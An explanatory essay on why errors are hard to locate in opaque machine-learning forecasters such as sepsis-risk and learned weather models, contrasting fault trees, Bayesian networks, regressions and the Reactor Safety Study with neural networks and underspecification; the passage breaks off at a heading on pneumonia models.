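# Opaque machine-learning models in safety-critical forecasting: finding where their errors lie

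## What a risk forecast is and where its errors can lie

A risk forecast is a stated probability, or a predicted value, for a harmful event within a set time. "This patient has an 18% chance of developing sepsis in the next twelve hours" is a risk forecast, and so is "London will reach 38°C on Tuesday afternoon". Doctors, meteorologists and engineers long made such forecasts with physical equations or small statistical models, whose parts they could check one at a time. Many now also use opaque models. Anyone with access can read their parameters, but no single parameter stands for anything a reviewer could check. When such a model fails on a ward or ahead of a heatwave, people can get hurt, and whoever runs it can often tell that the forecasts are bad well before they can tell what to repair.

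### From a forecast to an alarm

A nurse cannot do much with a forecast of 18%, so the hospital picks a threshold, and the software raises an alarm when the forecast crosses it. The patient above would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 15% but not at 25%. An alarm system can make two kinds of error, misses (events it did not forecast) and false alarms (forecast events that did not happen). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a hospital regards one miss as nine times as bad as one false alarm, and p is the probability of the event, an alarm is worth raising whenever 9p exceeds 1 − p, which is when p is above 10%.

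Weather services also apply thresholds to predicted values, and the alarm record can then be a poor guide to how accurate the forecasts were. If the threshold for a heat warning is 35°C, a forecast of 34.8°C on a day that reaches 35.2°C counts as a miss, though it was only 0.4°C too low. A forecast of 36°C counts as a success even if the day reaches 44°C and the forecast was 8°C too low.

### How a neural network produces a number

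Most opaque models in weather forecasting are neural networks. A network is made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

Here is an invented network with three units. Its inputs are a patient's heart rate and temperature, each measured in standard deviations above the average for patients. In this example, the heart rate is 1 and the temperature is 2.

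- Unit A: max(0, 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 1.0) = 0.8
- Unit B: max(0, −0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.2) = 1.0
- Output unit: 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.5

The "max(0, …)" turns negative sums into zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the three units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The output unit then uses the logistic function to convert −1.5 into a probability, 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 0.182, which gives a forecast of 18%.

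The parameters of a real network are not chosen by hand. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the parameters start as random noise and training corrects them by passing the network's prediction errors backwards through its layers. Suppose the patient above did develop sepsis. A common measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, here −ln 0.182 = 1.70. Calculus gives a slope for every parameter, which is the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. For the output unit's weight on A the slope is (0.182 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.65, so a larger weight would have meant a smaller error. Training moves each parameter slightly against its slope. With a step size of 0.01 this weight goes from 1.5 to about 1.507, the other eight parameters shift as well, and the forecast for the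 same patient rises from 18% to 21%. Engineers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, over many cases without ever deciding what unit A is for, and stop when the average error no longer falls or the computing budget runs out.

### Weather: two learned models and the physics they compete with

Conventional weather forecasting starts from an initial condition, an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and steps physical equations forward in time on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this with its Integrated Forecasting System. For years its best-known product was a single high-resolution run called HRES, which much of the research on learned models used as the benchmark. In May 2026, ECMWF removed the duplication between HRES and one member of its ensemble, and the name HRES is now obsolete (ECMWF, 2026).

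An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread indicates uncertainty. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, the centre runs 51 forecasts on a grid of about 9 km, out to 15 days. One of them, the control, uses the unaltered initial state and physics, and the other 50 use slightly altered versions of both. If 10 of the 51 forecasts show London above 38°C, a forecaster can estimate the risk at roughly 20%, which would not be possible from the control run alone.

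GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, replaces the equations with a neural network of 36.7 million parameters (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and computes the state six hours ahead. Each state holds 227 values at each of about a million grid points. The output is then fed back in as input, and forty such steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Training minimised the squared difference between forecast and recorded weather from 1979 to 2017, at first over one six-hour step and by the end over twelve. GraphCast beat HRES on about 90% of 1,380 comparisons, which largely explains why weather services took an interest in a model whose workings they could not interpret.

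Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, is a set of four networks with about 256 million parameters in total. They forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Errors accumulate with each step, so the system chains the networks to take as few steps as possible. A seven-day forecast uses the 24-hour network seven times. Bi and colleagues found that accuracy fell dramatically when they instead ran the one-hour network 168 times. Both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather give one predicted value for each variable, place and time, with no probability attached.

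Both models learned from ERA5 rather than from raw measurements. ERA5 is ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a physics model. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) points out that the physics comes from the version of the Integrated Forecasting System that ECMWF ran in 2016. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 relies on that model's estimate, so a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would also reproduce the estimate's mistakes.

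These are no longer the newest systems. ECMWF has had its own learned model in operation since February 2025, and it stopped running both of these in real time in May 2026. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the American weather service put a global model built on GraphCast into operation in December 2025.

### Hospitals: the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied hospitals where the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes. Epic counted 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100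 organisations still using version 1.

Version 1, released in 2018, is a penalized logistic regression. The small network above would be a logistic regression if A and B were removed and heart rate and temperature went directly into the output unit. The penalty discourages large weights during training and pulls the less useful ones towards zero. Each weight belongs to one named input, so a reviewer who can see the weights can challenge them. For example, Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, and a reviewer could object that a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

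Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, that ends in a number. Training builds one small tree, then a second to correct the errors of the first, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. The score comes from the sum of their numbers. Epic lets each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients.

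Version 2 is made of decision trees rather than the units and layers of a neural network, but it poses the same difficulty for anyone looking for a fault. The question about heart rate can appear in dozens of trees, and its effect in each depends on the answers before it. Someone could therefore print every tree and still not find where the model treats a fast heart rate wrongly.

### Detecting an error and locating it

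If the patient with the 18% forecast develops sepsis, the forecast may still be correct, because at that risk about one in five or six such patients will develop it. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the stated probability was exactly 0 or 1. Here the outcome is weak evidence that the forecast was too low. Sepsis is twice as probable at a risk of 36% as at 18%, so this case only doubles the odds in favour of the higher figure.

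Predicted values seem easier to fault because anyone can subtract the forecast from the observation, but the difference doesn't show whether a better forecast was possible. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) shows the ECMWF ensemble forecast for London on 19 July 2022, made three and a half days ahead, in which every member was below the temperature that London reached. Even with a faultless 50-member ensemble, the observation should land above every member about one time in 51, so this case alone doesn't show that the ensemble was at fault.

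The evidence has to come from many forecasts. Suppose 100 patients each receive a forecast of 18%, and 40 of them develop sepsis. If the forecasts were correct and the cases independent, the expected count would be 18, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a count of 40 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The forecasts are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies.

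Detecting an error means showing that the forecasts are wrong more often, or by more, than they should be. Locating it means showing which part of the data, the model or its use causes the wrong forecasts, so that changing that part removes them. The count of 40 does not show which part is responsible. The laboratory may have changed its units, or the hospital may have begun to admit sicker patients. Doctors may now order more tests, so that more patients meet the definition of sepsis, or the model may be wrong about the elderly. Any of these could produce the same count, and each needs a different repair. Weather researchers face a similar problem. In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) write that the origins of errors in learned weather models "remain insufficiently understood".

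### Seven places to look

1. The outcome label, meaning the record of whether the event happened. Wong and colleagues inferred a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody tested or treated therefore counts as healthy, and a correct warning about that patient counts as a false alarm. In weather, Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their evaluation because ERA5's rainfall has known biases.

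2. The input at the moment of the forecast. In weather this is the initial condition. In hospitals it may be a missing test: Epic advises against relying on version 2's scores in the first hour when no complete blood count is available.

3. The coverage of the training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes models that lost accuracy on images from MRI scanners other than those they had trained on. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it now meets. Record heat is an awkward instance. Wessel and colleagues define a record as a value above the ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017 at that place, month and hour. Those are GraphCast's training years, so by construction its training data held no example.

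4. The training objective. Suppose tomorrow will bring either 30°C or 40°C with equal probability. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35°C, and a warning set at 38°C stays silent in the face of an even chance of 40°C. Wessel and colleagues argue that muted extremes in models like GraphCast follow from this objective and need not indicate a defect in the network. Weighting matters as well: where HRES still beat GraphCast, it was disproportionately in the stratosphere, where the objective counted errors least.

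5. The learned function, which is the whole mapping from input to output that the parameters jointly fix. It can be poor even when the data and the objective are sound, because the design is too limited or training ended too soon. Bi and colleagues report that none of their four networks had fully converged when the computing budget ran out.

6. The threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues needed thresholds from 14 to 37. Each had adjusted its own copy of the model, so a threshold borrowed from another hospital could produce misses or false alarms with nothing wrong in the model itself.

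7. The use of the forecast. An alarm that leads to early treatment may prevent the very event it forecast, and then it looks false. Wong and colleagues also warn that alarms can change when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, which feeds back into the outcome label. A weather user who takes the control run for a certainty makes a simpler mistake.

A fault can also lie between two of these places. Early in 2026 Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started several learned models from the initial conditions of ECMWF's upgraded physics system. GraphCast's forecasts got worse, while Pangu-Weather's hardly changed. They attributed the difference to fine-tuning, an extra round of training on more recent data, which had made GraphCast more dependent on the older kind of initial conditions. ECMWF's own physics forecasts improved with the upgrade, so the new initial conditions were not bad. Returning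 to the old ones would restore GraphCast's performance, and retraining the network on the new ones might too. By the definition above, the input and the network are both correct locations for the fault, and the choice between them depends on which is easier to change.

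## How an error is traced in a classical probabilistic model

In a classical probabilistic model, each number or connection represents a stated assumption that an auditor can check, such as how often a pump fails. Fault trees, Bayesian networks and small regressions are examples. Watson at Bell Telephone Labs devised the fault tree in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile's launch control system, according to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*.

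### A fault tree with one wrong assumption

A fault tree begins with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the smaller failures that could produce it. AND and OR gates connect these failures, called basic events, to the top event.

A hypothetical flood pumping station has a main pump and a standby pump, either of which can do the job alone. The station fails if both pumps fail or if the power fails. Each time the station has to pump, the main pump fails with probability 0.02, the standby with probability 0.05 and the power with probability 0.001. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Adding the probability of a power failure gives the station a failure probability of about 0.002 each time it has to pump.

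The engineers should therefore expect two station failures in 1,000 demands, but they record 12. If the true rate were 0.002, a count that high would occur in about one in a million such records, so the tree is wrong somewhere. To find out where, the engineers compare expected and recorded failures one level down the tree. Suppose the station tries to start both pumps on every demand, and a pump counts as failed only if it had power.

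| Event | Expected in 1,000 demands | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump fails | 20 | 21 |
| Standby pump fails | 50 | 52 |
| Power fails | 1 | 1 |
| Both pumps fail together | 1 | 11 |
| Station fails | 2 | 12 |

All three basic events occurred at close to their assumed rates, but the two pumps failed together far more often than the tree assumed. The standby pump failed on 11 of the 21 demands when the main pump failed (52%), where the tree assumed 5%. The error is in multiplying 0.02 by 0.05, which is correct only if the pumps fail independently.

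Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several parts that should back each other up. They cannot tell from the counts alone what the event was. The pumps might share a faulty float switch, or a mechanic might make the same mistake on both. Suppose the incident reports show that debris had blocked the shared intake on 10 of the 11 occasions. The engineers then add a basic event, "intake blocked", with probability 0.010, and connect it to the top event through the "or" gate. This event now accounts for ten of each pump's failures, so they also lower the pumps' own failure probabilities to about 0.011 and 0.042 to avoid counting those failures twice.

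The repaired tree gives about 0.0115 failures per demand, or 11 to 12 in 1,000. Some of its agreement with the log is automatic because the new numbers come from that log, so a proper test needs new demands.

### How wrong would one number have to be?

An auditor often has no log as complete as this one and must decide which part to examine first. Importance measures rank the basic events by their influence on the top event. The Birnbaum measure, as PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis* defines it in a software manual, is the increase in risk when a component goes from working to failed:

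Birnbaum importance of A = P(top event, given that A fails) − P(top event, given that A works)

If the main pump in the original tree fails, the station fails if the standby pump or the power also fails, which has probability 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005 = 0.05095. If the main pump works, the station fails only if the power does, which has probability 0.001. The difference is about 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.02 for the standby pump and 0.999 for the power.

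These figures measure how much an error in one number changes the result. The station's observed failure rate was about 0.010 per demand higher than the tree predicted. For the main pump alone to explain this difference, its failure probability would have to be 0.010/0.05 = 0.20 higher than assumed, and the log would show about 220 main-pump failures instead of 21. The same calculation gives about 550 failures for the standby and 11 for the power. The log rules out all three explanations, so the auditor has reason to suspect the structure of the tree before anyone counts the joint failures.

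Another common measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, uses minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. The original tree has two minimal cut sets, the two pumps together and the power alone. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure* divides the probability that any minimal cut set containing a given basic event occurs by the probability of the top event. The result is 0.001/0.002 = 0.5 for each of the three basic events.

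Fussell-Vesely importance is the same for a power failure and a standby pump failure, while Birnbaum importance is 50 times higher for the power failure. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, suggest that importance should depend both on where an event sits in the tree and on how probable it is. The Birnbaum measure leaves out the event's own probability, so it rates a power failure highly because it is disastrous, even though it is rare. PTC advises engineers to treat such rankings only as guides. The rankings also reflect any mistakes in the tree. A blocked intake has no importance in the original tree, which omits it, but in the repaired tree its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.010/0.0115, or 0.87.

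### Checking a Bayesian network against counts

The gates in a fault tree describe effects that are certain, such as the station failing if both pumps fail. A Bayesian network can also describe influences that only change a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalising these networks. An arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

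The engineers might use such a network to forecast whether an intake will be blocked, based on the rain and whether staff cleaned the debris screen that week. They first fill in the table using judgment, then sort the same 1,000 demands into its rows.

| Rain | Screen cleaned | Assumed probability | Demands | Expected blockages | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Yes | 0.001 | 600 | 0.6 | 0 |
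| Moderate | No | 0.004 | 250 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Heavy | Yes | 0.010 | 110 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Heavy | No | 0.020 | 40 | 0.8 | 8 |

The probability for heavy rain and an uncleaned screen is wrong. If it were 0.02, the chance of eight or more blockages in 40 demands would be about one in a million. The engineers can replace it with 8/40 = 0.20 and leave the other three rows unchanged. The new figure is still rough, since eight blockages in 40 demands are compatible with a probability anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The record is even less informative about moderate rain with a clean screen, because zero blockages in 600 demands is consistent with a probability of either 0.001 or 0.0001.

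Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This network has an arrow from the intake to each pump but none between the pumps, which means the pumps should fail independently whenever the intake is clear. In the 990 demands when it was clear, the main pump failed 11 times, the standby pump 42 times, and both together once. If the failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 11 × 42/990, or about 0.5, which is compatible with the one observed.

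This kind of check becomes harder as networks grow. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 rows in its table, and most records will contain no cases for many of those rows. Experts then have to supply the missing probabilities. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts as one of the method's weaknesses.

### Checking the sign and size of a regression coefficient

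In a regression, the coefficient on an input shows how the forecast changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. For example, a hypothetical logistic regression for sepsis might include temperature, in degrees above normal, with a coefficient of 0.5. The positive sign makes sense because infections often cause fever.

A negative sign would need an explanation, though it would not prove an error. If the standard error is as large as the coefficient, the sign may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that two inputs measure nearly the same thing. For example, if the inputs are two heart-rate readings taken a minute apart, coefficients of +0.9 and −0.6 act almost like a single coefficient of +0.3, and neither means much alone. The reviewer can refit the model without one reading and check whether the sign of the other makes sense.

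To check the size of the temperature coefficient, the reviewer needs groups of patients who are alike apart from their temperature. Coefficients in a logistic regression add to the logarithm of the odds, so with a coefficient of 0.5 per degree Celsius, a temperature two degrees above normal multiplies the odds of sepsis by e^1.0, or 2.7. Suppose 2% of the patients at normal temperature developed sepsis, and 11% of those two degrees above normal did. The odds are 2/98 and 11/89, which differ by a factor of 6.06, so the coefficient should be about ln(6.06)/2 = 0.90 rather than 0.5.

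That is 1.8 times the coefficient in the model, and a change of one degree Celsius is a change of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. The developers very probably fitted the model to temperatures in Fahrenheit while the hospital is supplying them in Celsius. Converting the input would correct the forecasts without changing any coefficient.

### What the tracing depends on

These searches succeed because every part of the model represents something that someone can look up or measure. The figure of 0.05, for example, is the failure rate of one pump, which has its own log. Engineers can also observe the parts separately, so they don't have to rely on station failures for evidence about the intake. And they can replace one part without changing the rest, as with the single row of the probability table. This is harder in a regression than in a fault tree, because fitting sets all the coefficients together,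 and correcting one may mean refitting the others.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the same practice for power grids, where assessors diagram the generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. The paper adds that neural networks are not well suited to this method.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The largest early test of the approach was an attempt to calculate the probability of a nuclear meltdown. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts an earlier effort that failed. In 1953, the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford plant proposed estimating the probability of a disaster from the small malfunctions that would lead up to it. Within eight months, the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and its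 statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission tried again, using fault trees. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the team of more than 50 that produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). It examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 more. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, challenged the study in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

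In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the panel called the method sound. In one successful use of the method, the trees for one of the two reactor types showed that a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid flow only one way, accounted for the largest share of the meltdown probability. The problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978.

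But unlike the engineers at the pumping station, who had 12 failures to compare with their forecast, Rasmussen's team had none. No commercial reactor had melted down in several hundred reactor-years of operation. At 95% confidence, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only rates above about one per 100 reactor-years. The study's figure was lower than that, so reviewers could check the parts of the estimate but could not confirm the total from operating experience.

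#### What the tree leaves out

Nobody can find a missing failure mode by inspecting a fault tree, because every gate and number in it may be correct. Seven months before the study appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that should have been independent. Builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, which made the damage worse. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, but they repaired them in time and shut the reactor down safely. Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important way for an accident to start.

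The panel accepted that no tree can be mathematically complete and asked whether the omissions could be large enough to matter, which it took to mean doubling the overall risk. Its members disagreed. Some thought that missing accident sequences would raise the estimate by a small factor at most, since three years of further work had produced no new sequence of that size. Others felt a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience. Those three years of work are weak evidence for the first view, because analysts who had overlooked a sequence once could easily overlook it again.

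#### Rare failures and thin data

Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. They had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for a single rod but no adequate record of joint failures. If the rods fail independently, the joint probability is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If all three fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, it is 10⁻⁶. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and adopted their geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

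Lewis and colleagues thought the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to assume that the true value lay midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than that midpoint. As with the pumping station, the question is whether the failures are independent, but this case has no equivalent of the 11 joint failures that answered it there.

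The panel remarked that this calculation had caused more uproar than any other statistical issue in the study, though it was no more important to the conclusions than many others. Critics could prove it was wrong because it was mathematically well defined. Arguments over the more subjective parts tended to end with each side calling the other mistaken.

The only relevant event for the whole emergency shutdown system was a test of an American-designed reactor in Germany that found the system inoperable. One event in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 a year. The Commission's staff assumed that such a fault would last two weeks before a monthly test revealed it. They therefore estimated the chance that the system would be inoperable when needed at about 6 × 10⁻⁵, four to five times the study's estimate. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of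 the calculated rate to more than five times that rate.

Knowledge of the mechanism can expose an error without any counting. Four of the relief valves at Browns Ferry stopped working five and a half hours into the fire. An appendix to the study treated their failure time as random, with an exponential distribution and an average of five and a half hours, which gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and frequent use had emptied it. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that by the same reasoning a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

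#### Errors that cancel

Suppose the pumping station's main pump really fails with probability 0.04 and its standby with probability 0.025. The product is still 0.001, so the station's record will match the original tree's forecast. An engineer who corrects only the standby's figure will make the forecast worse. The engineer could find both errors from separate logs for the two pumps, but not from a record of station failures alone. Weather forecasters face a similar problem when errors in a model offset errors in its initial conditions.

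The reactor study's omissions and weak treatment of common causes made the risk look too low. Its use of cautious values from regulation made the risk look too high, and so did its failure to allow for operators improvising well, as they had at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the final probability was too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small.

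Other reviewers took a position on whether the risk estimates were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews by the power industry's research institute, concluded that the study's figures were most likely pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in a later critique of plant risk assessments, objected that they assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience showed. Neither side could test its view of the total risk because there were no meltdowns to count.

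The study was also hard to read, which limited how much the clear meanings of its parts could help reviewers find where a number came from. It was nearly a foot thick, and Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable" because they found it so hard to follow any one calculation from beginning to end. Some readers mistook its medians for means and concluded that it forecast fewer failures than it did.

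In January 1979 the Commission's chairman told Congress that the Commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Commission staff could still use parts of the study where the data were adequate, and could use the estimates to compare designs. The study had ranked small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were giving these too little attention. In March 1979 all three combined at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of a reactor core melted.

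## Why the same tracing fails in a neural network

The engineers could trace the pumping station's fault because each part of the tree stood for something they could look up, had its own record, and could be replaced without changing the others. The weights of a neural network have none of these properties.

### A weight has no meaning of its own

The small sepsis network described earlier computes:

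- A = max(0, 0.8h + 0.5t − 1.0)
- B = max(0, −0.6h + 0.9t − 0.2)
- log-odds of sepsis = 1.5A − 0.7B − 2.0

Here h and t are heart rate and temperature, in standard deviations above the average. Swapping units A and B, along with their weights, would leave every patient's forecast unchanged. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orderings, all giving the same forecasts, so "the fourth unit" has no consistent meaning across training runs.

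The weights can also change size without affecting the forecasts. A unit that uses max(0, …) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Multiplying everything inside its brackets by ten multiplies its output by ten, so an engineer could change A's incoming numbers to 8, 5 and −10, cut its outgoing weight from 1.5 to 0.15, and leave every forecast the same. A reviewer who read 0.8 as a moderate influence of heart rate would read 8 as an enormous one, even though both networks compute the same function.

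Multiplying the weights along a path removes this second ambiguity, since 0.8 × 1.5 and 8 × 0.15 are both 1.2. But the result applies only to patients for whom A is above zero. The effect of each input on the log-odds depends on which units are active:

| Units above zero | Effect of one more unit of h | Effect of one more unit of t |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.62 | 0.12 |
| A only | 1.20 | 0.75 |
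| B only | 0.42 | −0.63 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For a patient whose heart rate is one standard deviation below average and whose temperature is one above, only B is active, and the forecast is 5.2%. If the temperature rises by another standard deviation, the forecast falls to 2.8%. A regression with this error would have a negative coefficient on temperature, which a reviewer would spot at once. In this network, both weights on temperature are positive, and the error appears only when B, whose outgoing weight is negative, is active and A is not.

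The reviewer can list all four combinations of two such units, but ten units can have up to 1,024, and GraphCast has millions of parameters. Groups of units might still represent something together, but a reviewer can't find that out by reading the weights one at a time.

### One wrong output, several repairs

Unlike the standby pump, unit A has no log of its own. Hospital records show whether a patient developed sepsis, but nobody has a record of what A should have produced, so all the evidence about A comes from the final forecast.

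Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ = 2 and then by a weight w₂ = 3. For an input of 1, the output is 6, but it should be 12. Changing w₁ to 4 corrects it, as does changing w₂ to 6 or changing both to about 3.46. If locating an error means finding the part whose change removes it, either weight qualifies. Testing more inputs won't show which weight is wrong, because all three repairs give the same output for every input.

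Training will produce one of the possible repairs, but that repair is not evidence of where the fault was. Gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps, would end with weights of about 3.12 and 3.84. If the weights had started at 1 and 6, which also multiply to 6, it would have ended at about 1.93 and 6.22.

A second output can sometimes narrow the choice. Suppose w₁ also feeds another output through a weight of 5, and that output, 10, is correct. Raising w₁ to 4 would change it to 20, so an engineer who may change only one weight has to change w₂. In a large network, though, most weights affect the forecasts for many cases, and a change that corrects one forecast is likely to disturb others. Engineers usually retrain the network instead, which changes all the weights at once. A hospital that retrains a network to do better on elderly patients therefore has to test it again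 on young ones. In GraphCast, changing either the input or the network can remove the same error, so the ambiguity is not limited to the weights.

### When the data fit several functions

Swapping and rescaling units leaves the forecasts alone. A more dangerous ambiguity arises when the training data fit several functions whose forecasts differ elsewhere.

If a pump motor's two temperature sensors always agreed during training, a model could use the first reading, the second or their mean, and its predictions on data from that period would be the same in each case. If the first sensor later reads 90°C and the second 70°C, these three versions of the model would use 90°C, 70°C and 80°C. A version that used five times the first reading minus four times the second would have fitted the training data just as well, but it would now use 170°C.

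*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the same source as the training data. One of its examples is a classical epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, and the case counts determine only that difference.

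For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the model, infections would peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and 4.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair their fitting procedure returned depended on the starting value of D.

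A model with two meaningful parameters can therefore be underspecified too. But unlike a network's weight, D stands for something outside the model, so doctors can estimate it by following infected patients. That estimate also narrows the choice of β.

#### Retraining the same network

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network design repeatedly on the same data. In most experiments they changed only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They then compared the resulting networks on held-out data and on stress tests, which are cases chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way.

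Ten of these networks detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their accuracies differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

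Another experiment, on a task more like forecasting sepsis, used the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients to forecast acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Its 15 networks, five random seeds for each of three designs, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. Doctors diagnose this injury from blood creatinine, which most patients have tested on a routine morning round. A test at another hour often means that someone is already watching the patient closely, so a network can forecast partly from when staff order tests.

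To find out how much the networks did this, the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks became less accurate, and their scores spread further apart. Two networks that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their alarm decisions at different moments. Some of the change may be legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contained medical information.

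Larger networks and more data did not remove the problem. Thirty versions of a large image classifier averaged 86.2% on a standard test. The standard deviation of their scores was about 0.1 percentage points on that test and 1.9 points on pictures with heavily altered contrast.

Retraining can help narrow down the source of an error. When networks that differ only in their seed fail in different ways, the data did not determine that behaviour, and the developers need to add information or a constraint. When all of them fail in the same way, the cause more probably lies in something they share, such as the data or the training objective. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks also share arbitrary choices, such as the step size, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that changing seeds alone understates how much the data leave undetermined. A hospital that buys its model from a supplier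 usually cannot run this check.

Constraining a network does not necessarily make it less accurate. In a preliminary test, a kidney network trained without the time of day did as well on ordinary held-out data as one trained with it. Averaging many networks is a less dependable remedy, because some of them may do badly on the new cases that matter.

#### What later work adds

Later work has classified the errors of learned functions more finely, but the classes are hard to measure. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, distinguishes three errors. Approximation error is the gap between the true relationship and the best function the chosen design can express. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the possible cases. Optimization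 error remains when training stops short of the best function for those data. To measure approximation error, an auditor would have to know the true relationship, but the model is needed because that relationship is unknown.

The National Academies describe a drone controller that beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the course slightly, human champions easily outperformed it. The report attributes this to training that did not carry over to the new course. One controller's failure doesn't show whether a controller from another training run would have handled the change.

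### The pneumonia models

Retraining with new seeds would probably not have exposed the best-known error in medical machine learning, because the training data supported it.

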